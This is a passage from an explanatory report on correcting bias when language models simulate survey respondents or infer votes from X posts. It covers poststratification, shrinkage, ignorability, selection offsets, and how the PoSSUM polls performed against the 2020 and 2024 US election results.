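Bias also depends on the topic. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested fourteen language models on questions from a Pew survey about economic inequality, and eleven of them also on an international survey about national identity. Each simulated respondent's profile contained eight of a real person's answers to other questions, usually with demographic facts. The models reproduced group differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed group differences in attitudes to government and inequality.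 The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin, and larger models made them too. In the earlier formula, k would be about 1 for a question about debts and below 1, or even negative, for one about government. A correction learned from questions about household finances would therefore change the answers about government very little, although their error is larger.

A model's errors on topics that pollsters ask about every week are an especially bad guide to its errors on new topics. A correction based on THESEUS's small error on congressional voting intention would have left most of its error on the new-party question uncorrected.

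Tan and Zrnic apply exchangeability to whole questions. They use "task" to mean an estimation problem, such as finding the average rating that independents give to Muslims. They assume that the new task is exchangeable with earlier tasks for which human answers exist, and use the gaps between simulated and human results on those tasks to estimate how large the next gap is likely to be. In the election-study example, they used 33 ratings from the previous survey wave and aimed for 85 per cent coverage. The resulting intervals were wider than the naive ones and contained the true averages about as often as intended. Tan and Zrnic also prove that coverage falls gradually as the new task becomes less like the earlier ones.

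Such a guarantee holds on average over tasks and gives little assurance about any single one. Hou and Wang give an example in which nine tasks out of ten have 99 per cent coverage and the remaining, harder tenth have 59 per cent. Average coverage is the guaranteed 95 per cent, but intervals for the harder tasks miss about two times in five.

### Changes in time, wording and model version

A correction that uses last year's human answers assumes that the bias hasn't changed since. Because the bias is the difference between simulated and real opinion, it changes when either one does. Suppose last year, on the log-odds scale, real opinion θ was 0.4 and simulated opinion s was 0.8, so the bias δ was 0.4. This year real opinion has dropped to 0.1, but the model's training ended before the drop and it still gives 0.8. Subtracting last year's bias gives an estimate of 0.4, or 60 per cent, when the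 true figure is 52 per cent.

Repeating the simulation doesn't separate bias from real opinion. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research blog post, describes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr of opinions about plant-based meat alternatives. They ran the same survey in three weekly waves, collected three human samples and generated 21 sets of simulated responses with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could reproduce their own earlier results very well without matching the human results equally well. This consistency is partly good news for correction, since a calibration sample can measure a bias that stays the same. But three weeks is a short test, and opinions about meat substitutes probably don't change much in that time.

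Wording and model version also matter, because simulated answers change with both. Even improving the prompt after calibration is risky, because edits that bring simulated answers closer to those of individual people can move the overall distribution further from the human one, as *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026) found.

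### Who the profiles and the respondents represent

Even an unbiased language model gives a wrong population figure if the profiles leave out part of the population. Poststratification can give more weight to a group with few profiles, but it can't weight a group that has none. Kim's simulated teenagers, for example, were all nineteen, because the profile source contained nobody younger. A regression can fill the gap only by assuming that traits are related to answers in the missing group as they are in the others.

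A silicon sample can also have gaps even when its share of each trait matches the population. Suppose young women, young men, older women and older men each make up a quarter of the population, but the sample is half young women and half older men. The sample has the right shares of women and young people. If simulated support is 70 per cent among young women, 40 among young men and 50 in both older groups, the population figure should be 52.5 per cent, but the sample gives 60. Hou and Wang explain that matching each trait separately leaves an error whenever the effect of one trait depends on another. Matching the share of each combination of traits removes this error, provided that the sample includes some profiles with every combination.

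A further assumption, ignorability, concerns who within a cell enters the sample. Cerina and Duch state it as a condition on missing data. Let y_obs be the answers of the people in the sample, y_mis the answers that everyone else would have given, and R the record of who is in the sample. Ignorability requires that

p(y_mis | y_obs, R) = p(y_mis | y_obs)

We must assume that, given people's traits and the observed answers, knowing who is in the sample provides no further information about the missing answers. This lets a retired woman in Ohio who answers stand in for one who doesn't.

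Social media samples can easily violate the condition. Suppose a cell has 5,000 supporters of a candidate and 5,000 opponents, and 2 per cent of the supporters post about the election but only 1 per cent of the opponents do. The sample then contains 100 supporters and 50 opponents, so support looks like 67 per cent instead of 50. Giving the cell its correct weight in the population doesn't change this estimate. On the logit scale, the error is the logarithm of the ratio between the two posting rates, here ln 2 (about 0.69), whatever the true level of support. It adds to θ just as δ does, and it can't be separated from θ using the posts alone either. Cerina and Duch use the term online selection for this process, in which the answer itself affects who enters the sample, and they add a correction term for it to the regression. The size of the correction has to come from information outside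 the sample.

The people in the calibration sample chose to answer, whereas nobody chooses to be in the profiles that a researcher copies from the census. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) deals with this self-selection in ordinary polls of congressional districts. A regression on respondents estimates the Republican share among people who respond and have the district's demographic mix, which may differ from the share among the district's voters. The paper's corrections estimate this difference from an earlier election and apply it to the current one, assuming it has stayed about the same.

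### Selection bias and response bias

The total error of a simulated survey has two parts, and poststratification removes only one. For each group g, let p_g be its share of the population, q_g its share of the profiles, μ_g the human figure and ν_g the simulated one. Hou and Wang write the error as

Σ (q_g − p_g) × ν_g + Σ p_g × (ν_g − μ_g)

The first sum is selection bias, the error from the wrong mix of profiles. The second is response bias, the error in the answers themselves. In the example of two equal groups, the sums were −8 and +10 points. Poststratification replaces q_g with p_g, which makes the first sum zero. The second sum doesn't contain q_g, so reweighting can't reduce it. Online selection within a cell is also part of the second sum, because it makes the cell's own figure wrong. Poststratification therefore corrects for selection only to the extent that selection depends on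 the traits that define the cells.

The most direct test with silicon samples is *Do richer personas improve LLM survey simulation?*, a 2026 working paper by Andrew Gordon and colleagues. Gordon leads research at Prolific, which recruits people for online studies and so benefits if human respondents remain necessary. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, the researchers surveyed a politically representative sample of 996 Americans on politics and consumer topics and had an AI moderator interview them. They then simulated the answers using no profile, demographic profiles alone, and demographic profiles plus interview transcripts.

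Simulating individuals from demographic profiles roughly tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model once for the overall distribution. Using transcripts halved the loss of variety but still did worse than the single request. Asking for the probability of each answer for each profile, instead of one answer, cut the error by 35 to 48 per cent. The researchers then applied the same MRP procedure to the simulated respondents as to the human sample. According to Kim's summary, this left the remaining error unchanged.

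The first sum was probably small because the profiles described people from a sample that was already politically representative, so the weights had little to correct. MRP also includes shrinkage, so the result is some evidence against relying on shrinkage too, though only from one study and one way of building the regression. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with reweighting alone. When they gave each cell its population share, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and human answers, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was essentially unchanged.

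### What a researcher can check in advance

Researchers can detect some violations of these assumptions before collecting any human answers. Comparing the source of the profiles with the stratification frame, cell by cell, shows whether the profiles cover the population. It is also easy to test whether the bias is stable across prompts, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. True opinion doesn't depend on that order, so if reversing it moves s by 0.3, the bias has moved by 0.3. The test doesn't show how large the bias is under either order.

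*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes quality tests that researchers can run early in a project, before paying for a large human survey. One of them checks logical consistency. For instance, support for allowing abortion after rape should be at least as high as support for allowing it in all circumstances. A simulation that violates this is certainly wrong, but a simulation can pass the test and still overstate support by 10 points on both questions.

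A common check is whether the simulation reproduces known differences between groups, such as Republicans being more conservative than Democrats. Wang and colleagues show why passing this check proves little. They gave the model each person's earlier answers with the demographic record of someone else, chosen at random, and grouped the simulated answers by that record. The differences between groups came mainly from the demographic record and much less from the earlier answers. A model that relies on demographics will get a known difference right when the stereotype is accurate, but that success doesn't carry over to questions where the stereotype is wrong.

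Testing whether a correction carries over requires human answers. The usual method is to hide the human answers for some cells or questions, estimate the bias from the others, and compare the corrected figures with the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues propose an audit with a narrower purpose. Survey organisations would use questions they have already asked to decide for which estimates the language model may receive respondents' demographic records. Applying the audit's result to a new question still assumes that the question is similar to the past ones.

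Ignorability is the hardest assumption to check because doing so requires data on the people who didn't respond. Elections provide such data, since the official count includes voters who never answer polls or post online. Policy questions have no such count, and the best available reference is usually another survey with nonrespondents of its own. Hou and Wang suggest calculating how wrong the result could be if the assumption fails. For example, the model's average error among respondents might differ from its average error in the whole population by up to 3 points in one group and 5 in another of equal size. The corrected total could then be off by as much as 4 points, and the difference between the groups by as much as 8. The researcher has to choose the 3- and 5-point limits without help from the simulated responses.

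## Can shrinkage correct the answers when there are no human answers to compare with?

A researcher who has no human answers to a question can still shrink the simulated ones to try to remove some of their error. Roberto Cerina of the University of Amsterdam and Raymond Duch of Nuffield College, Oxford, have used this idea in election polls, in which a language model infers users' votes from their posts on X. The 2024 version, PoSSUM (Protocol for Surveying Social-media Users with Multimodal LLMs), uses a model that can read profile photos as well as text. Cerina ran five PoSSUM polls between mid-August and late October 2024, each with about 1,000 users.

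### From accounts to a table of answers

Each poll begins with a search of X for posts from the previous seven days. Cerina used one query naming all the candidates because separate queries would inflate support for the minor ones. With six candidates and equal numbers of posts for each, a candidate mentioned in 1 per cent of posts would account for a sixth of the sample. Other queries, on trending topics, balance the sample because people who post about politics are more likely to vote than other people. Half of the posts may come from the political query and half from the trending topics, a split that Cerina admits is arbitrary.

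A time filter then limits how often very active users can enter, for example to one response each in 30 days. GPT-4o screens out bots, organisations and foreign accounts, but Cerina keeps clearly American users even if their state is unknown.

The last filter applies quotas. X users are richer and better educated than other Americans, but about 22 per cent of the population uses the platform, so a long enough search should find even uncommon kinds of people. Cerina sets the quotas by drawing a random sample of, say, 1,500 people from the stratification frame and counting how many fall into each combination of sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote. One set of quotas had places for six white women aged 45 to 54 with a household income of $75,000 to $100,000 who had voted Democratic. GPT-4o guesses a new user's traits from the profile and usually a single post, and the software drops the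 user if the quota for that combination is full.

Some places in the sample stay empty. When that poll still had 647 people to find, the software had found all six of these women but neither of the two Black male Democratic voters over 65 with incomes below $25,000. Cerina and Duch (2024), in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, treat the empty places as missing data, which the regression fills in under the ignorability assumption.

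Small changes in prompt wording can change the vote that GPT-4o infers for the remaining users, so Cerina uses four prompts. One uses the same list of candidates for every user, another lists only those on the ballot in the user's state, and a third adds the state's past election results. The fourth requests the vote together with the demographic traits. Cerina takes the most frequent answer and breaks ties at random.

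GPT-4o also gives each answer a speculation score, from 0 if the user's profile and posts determine the answer to 100 if they contain nothing relevant. Cerina and Duch class scores above 80 as highly speculative. The estimates that Cerina compares with the election results include users with such scores. The labels for these users must come mostly from GPT-4o's general picture of that type of person, which is how stereotypes enter the labels.

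### The regression

The result is a table with one row per user, containing inferred traits and an inferred choice. In 2024, the choice had seven options: the Democrat, the Republican, four other candidates and staying home. A logit only handles two options, so Cerina uses its extension to several, the softmax. For user i and option j,

y_i ~ Categorical(π_i1, …, π_iJ)

π_ij = exp(μ_ij) / Σ_k exp(μ_ik)

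Here y_i is the inferred choice, J is the number of options, π_ij is the probability that user i chooses option j, and μ_ij is a score that the regression predicts. The scores of the other options are relative to the Democrat's. If a user's scores are 0 for the Democrat, 0.4 for the Republican and −0.5 for staying home, and there are no other options, the probabilities are 32, 48 and 20 per cent. The score is a sum:

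μ_ij = α_j + λ_state,j + η_age,j + η_income,j + γ_sex,j + γ_ethnicity,j + γ_vote2020,j + Σ_k β_kj × z_state,k + ζ_vote2020,j × ν_state,j

| Term | What it describes | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| α | How popular the option is overall | Separate for each option |
| γ | Effects of sex, ethnicity and 2020 vote | Random effects around zero |
| η | Effects of age and income | Random walk |
| λ | Effect of the state | Spatial (BYM2) |
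| β × z | Known facts about the state | Separate for each fact |
| ζ × ν | Personal past vote combined with the state's past vote | Random effects around zero |

The random effects work like the state effects in ordinary MRP, and σ is the standard deviation of each family's bell curve. Cerina and Duch, in their study of the 2020 election, give σ a weak prior, the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of that prior lies below 1, and a σ of 1 allows typical groups to be as far apart as 27 and 73 per cent.

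Age and income have an order, and the random walk uses it. Each bracket's effect comes from a bell curve centred on the effect of the bracket below it:

η_a ~ N(η_a−1, σ)

If the effect is 0.1 for people aged 35 to 44 and 0.3 for those aged 55 to 64, and the sample includes hardly anyone aged 45 to 54, the estimate for that middle group will be close to 0.2. With an ordinary random effect, it would be close to zero.

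BYM2 applies the same idea to a map. The letters refer to Besag, York and Mollié, who proposed the original version in 1991. A state's effect has a part of its own, φ, and a part that it shares with its neighbours, ψ:

λ = σ × (√(1 − ξ) × φ + √(ξ / ε) × ψ)

The prior for ψ centres on the average ψ of the neighbouring states, and is tighter for states with more neighbours. The constant ε puts the two parts on the same scale. The model estimates ξ, which lies between 0 and 1. The estimate for a state with few users relies on its neighbours if ξ is near 1 and on the national average if ξ is near 0. States without neighbours, such as Hawaii, have only their own part.

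The facts z contain information that no user supplies. For the Republican, z is the party's share in the state in 2020. For staying home, it is the share of people who stayed home that year. For the minor candidates, it includes whether the candidate is on the state's ballot. These terms let the model distinguish between states even where the sample is tiny.

Users whose state is unknown share a single effect in place of a state effect. They still help estimate how age or past vote relates to the 2024 choice, and Cerina drops their shared effect when predicting. To combine the five polls, he adds a random walk over polls, which can model a national trend but not a separate trend for each state.

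Cerina then poststratifies the estimates with a frame from the census bureau's American Community Survey. To add the 2020 vote to the frame, he fits another hierarchical model to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which has 60,000 human respondents, and adjusts the frame to match each state's known result. He also redraws the cell counts for each of about 500 posterior draws, so uncertainty about past votes carries over into the final figures. PoSSUM uses no human answers to the 2024 question, but it does use a great deal of human data on how people voted before.

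### Does the smoothing undo stereotypes?

Cerina justifies smoothing simulated answers by saying that it corrects exaggerated group differences "to some degree". He did not measure how much it corrects them, and he leaves MRP's contribution to the polls' accuracy for later research.

The pooling formula shows when the argument can hold. In the example of the ten women, the prior counted for 20 respondents and their own answers for ten. In general, if the prior counts for κ respondents, the weight on a group's own n answers is

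n / (n + κ)

Suppose that 55 per cent of a group would really say yes, the simulation gives 75 per cent, and the other groups average 50 per cent. With κ = 20, the estimate depends heavily on how many simulated answers there are:

| Simulated answers | Weight on them | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 75% |

The estimate is right with five answers, but only by luck. With 1,000 answers from the same language model, almost all of the exaggeration returns, because the extra answers repeat the stereotype without making it more accurate.

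If the simulated difference is k times the real one, shrinkage fully corrects it only when the weight is 1/k, that is, when n = κ / (k − 1). For a k of 2.5, this means about 13 answers. The researcher needs to know k to choose that number, but can't determine it from simulated answers alone.

A hierarchical model also estimates κ, and this makes the problem worse, because the more a language model exaggerates group effects, the less the hierarchical model shrinks its answers. On the logit scale, near 50 per cent, κ is roughly 4/σ², where σ is the spread of the group effects. If real groups have a σ of 0.45, κ is about 20. If the language model stretches every effect by 2.5, the hierarchical model estimates a σ of about 1.1, and κ falls to about 3. The weight on ten answers then rises from 0.33 to 0.76.

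PoSSUM has some protection because finding real accounts takes money and time, which limits its sample size n. With about 1,000 users, the average state has around 20, so at κ = 20 the state's own answers get about half the weight. But the regression estimates the effect of sex from about 500 users per category, with a weight of 0.96, and the effect of an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of the sample from about 100, with a weight of 0.83. Shrinkage therefore leaves stereotypes about these large groups almost unchanged. Cerina and Duch expect minimal shrinkage for traits with fewer than three categories. A silicon sample built from demographic profiles has no such limit on n, so a researcher could quickly remove nearly all the shrinkage by generating more answers.

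Structured priors don't solve this either. A random-walk prior smooths out jagged differences between neighbouring age groups, but many stereotypes are already smooth. Suppose true support for a party rises by 0.1 on the logit scale from each age bracket to the next, while simulated support rises by 0.3. The steps are equal, so there is no jaggedness to remove, and with enough simulated answers the estimated slope stays three times too steep. The spatial prior has the same weakness when the language model exaggerates how conservative a whole region is, because neighbouring states share the error.

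### Ways to keep the shrinkage

A researcher could keep the shrinkage by fixing a tight prior instead of estimating its width, but would have to tighten it whenever the sample grew, because any fixed prior loses influence as answers accumulate. Keeping the weight at 0.4 with 1,000 answers per group requires a κ of 1,500, or a σ of about 0.05. With 10,000 answers per group, σ has to be about 0.016.

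Discounting the likelihood is more practical. The researcher raises the likelihood of the simulated answers to a power between 0 and 1, so each answer counts as a fraction of a respondent. At a power of 0.013, 1,000 simulated answers count as 13. If the power is inversely proportional to the sample size, generating more answers does not change their total weight. The bias term δ from the last section has a similar effect, because its variance does not fall as n grows.

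Each of these methods needs a weight that sets how far to trust the simulation, and without human answers that weight is a guess. A wrong guess can even move the answers in the wrong direction. In the THESEUS experiment, the simulated party groups were already too close together, so the right weight would have been above 1.

Shrinkage, however strong, cannot correct a shift that all groups share. Suppose the true figures for three equally large groups are 40, 50 and 60 per cent and the language model gives 50, 60 and 70. Shrinkage pulls the groups toward their common centre, but the hierarchical model estimates that centre from the language model's answers, so it is 60 instead of 50. Complete pooling gives 60 per cent for every group, which removes the differences between groups but leaves the population estimate ten points too high. The term α would have to absorb the shift, but its prior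 is too wide to do so, with a standard deviation of 10 on the logit scale in the 2020 study. A tight prior on α would help only if the researcher already knew roughly how popular each option was.

This matters for minor candidates. PoSSUM overstated support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Cornel West, and Cerina suggests one possible explanation is that GPT-4o's training data ended when third parties still looked competitive. Such an error would raise Kennedy's share in every group.

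### Wrong traits

The regression also treats the inferred traits as correct. PoSSUM missed most of the shift of Hispanic voters toward the Republicans, and Cerina thinks GPT-4o may have labelled right-leaning Hispanics as white. If 45 of 100 Hispanic users support the Republican and 55 the Democrat, and the language model classifies 15 of the Republican supporters as white, the Republican share among the remaining 85 is about 35 per cent. Poststratification then applies that share to the whole Hispanic population. Shrinkage toward other groups might move the figure in the right direction, but the size of the correction would be unrelated to the mislabelling.

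In the 2020 study, Cerina and Duch had both GPT-3.5 and crowd workers classify X users. Human and machine labels usually agreed more often than chance, except on education. To measure the effect of the disagreements, they compared the machine with a second human rater who agreed closely with the first. Per 1,000 users, the machine would place 590 more than that rater in the income bracket above $100,000 and 183 more among college graduates. The inferred 2020 vote showed no significant difference. The crowd workers were also guessing, so these figures measure disagreement, not error. Still, a user labeled with the wrong income bracket ends up in the wrong cell, and more pooling between brackets doesn't move the user to the right one.

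In Cerina's pilot runs, GPT-4o seemed to overstate how strongly people without a college degree supported Trump, so he replaced education with income in the quotas and the regression. He later regretted basing this choice on anecdotal evidence, and suspects that the change made the estimates worse.

### Attenuation bias

Even when the answers are accurate, shrinkage pulls estimates for unusual groups too close to the average, which statisticians call attenuation bias. Cerina observes that the error in a state is roughly proportional to the distance between the candidate's true result there and the candidate's average across states. If the average is 50 per cent and a model removes a tenth of every gap, it estimates 68 per cent in a state where the true result is 70, and 51.8 per cent where the true result is 52. The model predicts the right winner in both states but understates the landslide.

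Partial pooling is one cause, and another is that the regression gives each trait the same effect in every state. White voters in Alabama are far more Republican than white voters in Vermont, but a model with one effect for being white can separate them only through their other traits and the state terms.

A "deep" model, with effects for all combinations of traits and states, would avoid much of this attenuation. Cerina used one with all two-way and three-way combinations for the stratification frame, where he had 60,000 human answers. He decided against one for the inferred votes because it would take long to fit and would reproduce the stereotypes and the peculiarities of X users in more detail. The pooling he wants for reducing the stereotypes also causes the attenuation, so he has to choose where to relax it.

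He relaxes it with the last term in the regression, ζ × ν. Here ν is the option's 2020 share in the state, standardised so that 0 is average. Each group of past voters has its own ζ, which sets how strongly the state's past result changes that group's choice. Suppose the other terms give 2020 Trump voters a score of 2 for voting for him again. If the Democrat were the only alternative, 88 per cent of them would do so in every state. With ζ = 0.5, the score rises to 3 where ν is 2, which gives 95 per cent, and falls to 1 where ν is −2, which gives 73 per cent. Strongly Republican and strongly Democratic states therefore move away from the average again.

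The interaction uses official results for ν, so a language model's stereotypes don't influence which states the interaction separates. It was only a partial remedy, since Cerina still attributes much of the error in the final poll to attenuation in uncompetitive states. It also requires an earlier measurement of the same opinion in every state. Elections provide one, but a new policy question usually has no such measurement to use as ν.

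### Correcting for who posts

Neither smoothing nor the interaction corrects for online selection, where supporters of one candidate are more likely to post than supporters of another. To correct for it, Cerina and Duch adapted Gary King and Langche Zeng's 2001 method for studying rare events. The final version of their 2023 preprint appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in March 2026.

The method corrects the baseline of a logistic regression when people enter the sample at different rates depending on the answer itself. For each option, let N₁ be the number of people in the population who choose it and N₀ the number who don't, and let n₁ and n₀ be the same counts in the sample. The regression includes a fixed number, called an offset:

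offset = log[(n₁ / N₁) / (n₀ / N₀)]

In the earlier example of the evenly split cell, supporters posted at twice the rate of opponents, so the offset is log 2, or 0.69. The sample's 67 per cent support also has a logit of 0.69. The researcher includes the offset when fitting the regression, so the baseline doesn't account for the difference in posting rates, and leaves it out when predicting. The prediction is therefore a logit of 0, or 50 per cent.

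Only the ratio of N₁ to N₀ matters, so the researcher needs the option's share in the population, not the counts. For 2020, Cerina and Duch took this share from the average of the national forecasts by the polling site FiveThirtyEight. The corrected poll therefore gets its national level from surveys of people and the differences between states and groups from the posts. The method treats the national share as exact, so the intervals do not reflect any error in it. If the forecasts put a candidate at 48 per cent when the truth is 50, the estimate for every close state falls by about two points.

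Cerina and Duch tested the correction in a simulation without a language model. They created 150 artificial populations, each with a million people whose choices among three options were known, and drew samples of 100 to 10,000 people. In random samples everyone was equally likely to take part, while in selected samples the chance depended on a person's choice, by an amount that varied between cells. The table shows how much worse the estimates for areas were with selected samples than with random ones. RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors extra weight.

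| Model for the selected sample | Extra bias (points) | Extra RMSE (points) | Loss of coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary priors, no offset | 9.4 | 8.7 | 43.5 |
| Structured priors, no offset | 9.3 | 8.4 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary priors, with offset | 1.6 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| Structured priors, with offset | 1.5 | 2.8 | 15.0 |

The offset removed most of the bias. The structured priors barely changed the bias and reduced the RMSE by at most half a point. Cerina and Duch call these gains "very minimal", even though they had deliberately exaggerated how similar neighbouring areas were, which should help a spatial prior most. The study suggests that structured priors generally add little to an ordinary multilevel model, but it does not test whether they reduce stereotyping, because the artificial people's answers were all accurate.

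The offset worked until selection became so extreme that fewer than about 30 per cent of an option's supporters were available for the sample. It didn't fully restore coverage, though, and coverage fell further as the selected samples grew, as it does whenever some bias remains. The offset is a single number per option, so it can't correct for young supporters of a candidate posting much more than old ones, unless this difference follows the other terms in the regression.

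The correction addresses selection, not LLM bias, and Cerina and Duch state that they left the language model's labels uncorrected. But because the counts n₁ and n₀ come from the inferred votes, the offset also removes approximately any shift toward one candidate that the language model applies equally to every group on the logit scale. This happens only because the offset ties the national total to outside polls. The offset does not correct exaggerated differences between groups.

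PoSSUM's 2024 model, as Cerina describes it, has no such offset, so it doesn't tie the national total to other polls. Cerina and Duch recommend the offset whenever a reliable figure for the population exists. They write that researchers who leave it out can still produce a national estimate from social-media posts, but do so "at their own peril".

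## How close did corrected polls come to election results?

Cerina and Duch compared their estimates for the 2020 American presidential election with the official state results, and Cerina did the same for PoSSUM in 2024. They measure most errors on the margin, the Republican share of the vote minus the Democratic share. If a poll puts the Republican 2 points too low and the Democrat 2 points too high, the margin is off by 4, so errors on the margin look about twice as large as errors on one candidate's share.

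### The 2020 election

Cerina and Duch collected about 3 million English-language posts mentioning Trump or Biden, by 492,539 users, between July 2020 and election day. They chose 4,459 users with at least ten posts and prompted GPT-3.5 to infer each user's traits and vote from ten of those posts. Their regression included the offset, which takes the national level of support from FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

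For comparison, they fitted the same model to other samples. One contained 30,154 users, whom GPT-3.5 labelled from only five posts each. In another, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labelled almost the same users as in the ten-post sample. The 2,492 workers also reported their own traits and votes. The last sample came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), which recruits a random sample of households.

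The table also includes FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts and a "uniform swing", which adds the true change in the national margin to each state's 2016 margin. The uniform swing could not have been calculated before the vote, but it shows how well past results predict state margins once the national margin is known. Errors are in points on the margin, a negative average error means the estimates favoured Biden too much, and coverage refers to 90 per cent intervals.

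| Data | People | Average error | RMSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X users, GPT-3.5 labels, 10 posts | 4,459 | −5 | 6 | 65% |
| X users, GPT-3.5 labels, 5 posts | 30,154 | −9 | 10 | 14% |
| X users, crowd workers' labels, 10 posts | 4,293 | −9 | 11 | 47% |
| Crowd workers' own votes | 2,492 | 0 | 9 | 84% |
| ANES respondents | 8,280 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts | – | −4 | 5 | 88% |
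| Uniform swing from 2016 | – | 1 | 3 | – |

With ten posts per user, the AI poll was nearly as accurate as FiveThirtyEight's forecasts. Cerina and Duch estimate that the AI poll cost less than one cent per user, compared with more than 70 dollars per ANES respondent. But the ANES estimates and the uniform swing both had half the AI poll's error.

Most of the AI poll's error was a general shift toward Biden. Without it, the typical error would have been roughly 3 points (√(6² − 5²), using rounded published figures), close to the figures for ANES and the uniform swing. Cerina and Duch attribute the shift to a shortage of Republicans among the X users, which the offset did not fully correct. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts also favoured Biden, but they were probably not the main cause, since the ANES estimates used the same offset and had no average error.

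The error depended heavily on the quality of the labels. Crowd workers and GPT-3.5 read the posts of nearly the same users, but the error was 11 points with the workers' labels and 6 with GPT-3.5's. Cerina and Duch suspect that the workers tired of a long and demanding task. GPT-3.5 also did worse with five posts per user than with ten, even though the five-post sample was seven times as large. The larger sample gave narrow intervals around the wrong values, so only 14 per cent of them contained the true margin.

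A serious weakness of this test is that GPT-3.5 could have learned the election results, since its training data ended in September 2021, ten months after the election. Cerina and Duch accept that this probably affected the labels. But they think it implausible that GPT-3.5 adjusted the labels to reproduce the state totals, because it labelled each user separately. A test on a future election would avoid this problem.

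### The 2024 election

PoSSUM was such a test. Cerina and Duch published estimates from the first two polls on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the vote, and Cerina posted all five on GitHub and X. The last poll covered about 1,050 users and ran from 17 to 26 October. It put Trump's chance of winning at 65 per cent and predicted the right winner everywhere except Nevada. The table shows its accuracy across all the states and the District of Columbia, and in the seven swing states.

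| | All states | Swing states |
|---|---|---|
| Correct winner | 50 of 51 | 6 of 7 |
| RMSE on the margin | 7.3 points | about 3 points |
| Average error | 2.6 points against Trump | 1.2 points against Trump |
| Rank correlation with the true margins | 0.97 | negative |
| 90% intervals containing the true margin | 61% | 6 of 7 |

Attenuation bias explains why the error was so much larger outside the swing states, since it shrinks the estimated margin in landslides but rarely changes the winner. It also helps explain the poor coverage. The 90 per cent intervals should have contained the true margin in about 46 of 51 states, but did so in about 31. The intervals allow for the small sample, but the model has no term for errors in GPT-4o's labels.

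The swing states are the hard part of the forecast, since almost any method gets California and Wyoming right. But Trump won all seven, so any forecast that leaned slightly toward him in each would have called them all correctly. PoSSUM did not put the seven in the right order, as the negative rank correlation shows. Its success there depended mainly on estimating the overall balance between the candidates accurately.

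Part of that balance may have come from overestimating minor candidates. When Cerina fitted the model to all 4,982 responses from the five polls, it overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s share by 3.6 points in the average state and Cornel West's by 3.0. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.8 points, but PoSSUM's interval for his lead there ran from 1 to 6.6. Cerina thinks the overestimates are a likely cause of this miss, because West appeals mainly to Democrats and every vote wrongly given to him probably came from Harris.

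Cerina offers other explanations for these overestimates besides outdated training data. The search for political posts named every candidate, which may have brought in too many supporters of the minor ones. Kennedy had endorsed Trump but remained on the ballot in many states, and neither GPT-4o's training data nor the prompt included the endorsement. Cerina cannot test these explanations on the old data because OpenAI has since changed the model.

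### Errors for groups of voters

Official results do not record how each ethnic or age group voted, so Cerina compared PoSSUM's estimates for these groups with an average of human polls from about the same time. The table shows how far each group's margin moved toward the Republicans since 2020. For comparison, the last column shows how much YouGov, a large online pollster, differed from an average of the other human polls.

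| Group | Shift in PoSSUM | Shift in human polls | PoSSUM's error | YouGov's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters (official result) | 2.5 | 5.9 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| White | 1.9 | 3.9 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 | 0.4 | −10.1 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 | −17.8 | −6.3 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 4.4 | 10.3 | −5.9 | −14.6 |
| Aged 65 or older | 0.0 | −3.0 | 3.1 | 10.5 |

PoSSUM missed almost the whole shift among Hispanic voters, perhaps because GPT-4o labelled right-leaning Hispanics as white. Cerina attributes the weak results in Arizona and Nevada to this error, and the correct calls in Georgia and North Carolina to an accurate estimate for Black voters. PoSSUM's error was even larger for voters aged 18 to 25, at 19.5 points, but that comparison is less reliable because many pollsters group these voters with older ones.

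PoSSUM got the direction of the shift right for every group except the oldest, which Cerina presents as strong evidence that it learned something new. But 12 of the 13 groups had moved toward the Republicans in the human polls, so predicting a Republican shift for every group would have scored just as well. The sizes of the shifts are better evidence, and PoSSUM's estimates of them were mixed. They were very good for Black voters but poor for Hispanic voters and for college graduates, whose shift PoSSUM underestimated by 10 points.

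The polls were less useful for following the campaign. Cerina estimates only an 18 per cent probability that PoSSUM's national margin moved in step with the polling average over its five polls. He calls this test inconclusive, since five small polls can show little about trends, and YouGov did not do much better. In 2020, the AI poll's daily estimates had a correlation with FiveThirtyEight's polling average of 0.83 for Biden but only 0.2 for Trump.

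### PoSSUM and human pollsters

Cerina also compared PoSSUM's state estimates with 464 state polls by 137 pollsters, using each pollster's last poll in each state. PoSSUM's typical error was about the same as the average pollster's in the same states. It was 3.3 points smaller than CNN/SSRS's, 1.1 smaller than YouGov's and 0.5 smaller than that of the *New York Times* and Siena College, but 1.4 points larger than Emerson's and 2.2 larger than AtlasIntel's. PoSSUM had smaller errors than the most highly rated pollsters mainly because they underestimated Trump more than PoSSUM did.

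Cerina argues that the comparison favours the human pollsters because they choose which states to poll. But they often choose competitive states, where PoSSUM's errors were smallest. PoSSUM's estimate for a state also draws on users in every other state and on the 2020 results, while Cerina calculated each pollster's figure only from its own respondents in that state. A fairer comparison would use a human sample in the same regression. Cerina and Duch did this for 2020. The ANES sample was almost twice the size of the AI poll's and had half the error.

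### How much did the simulated answers contribute?

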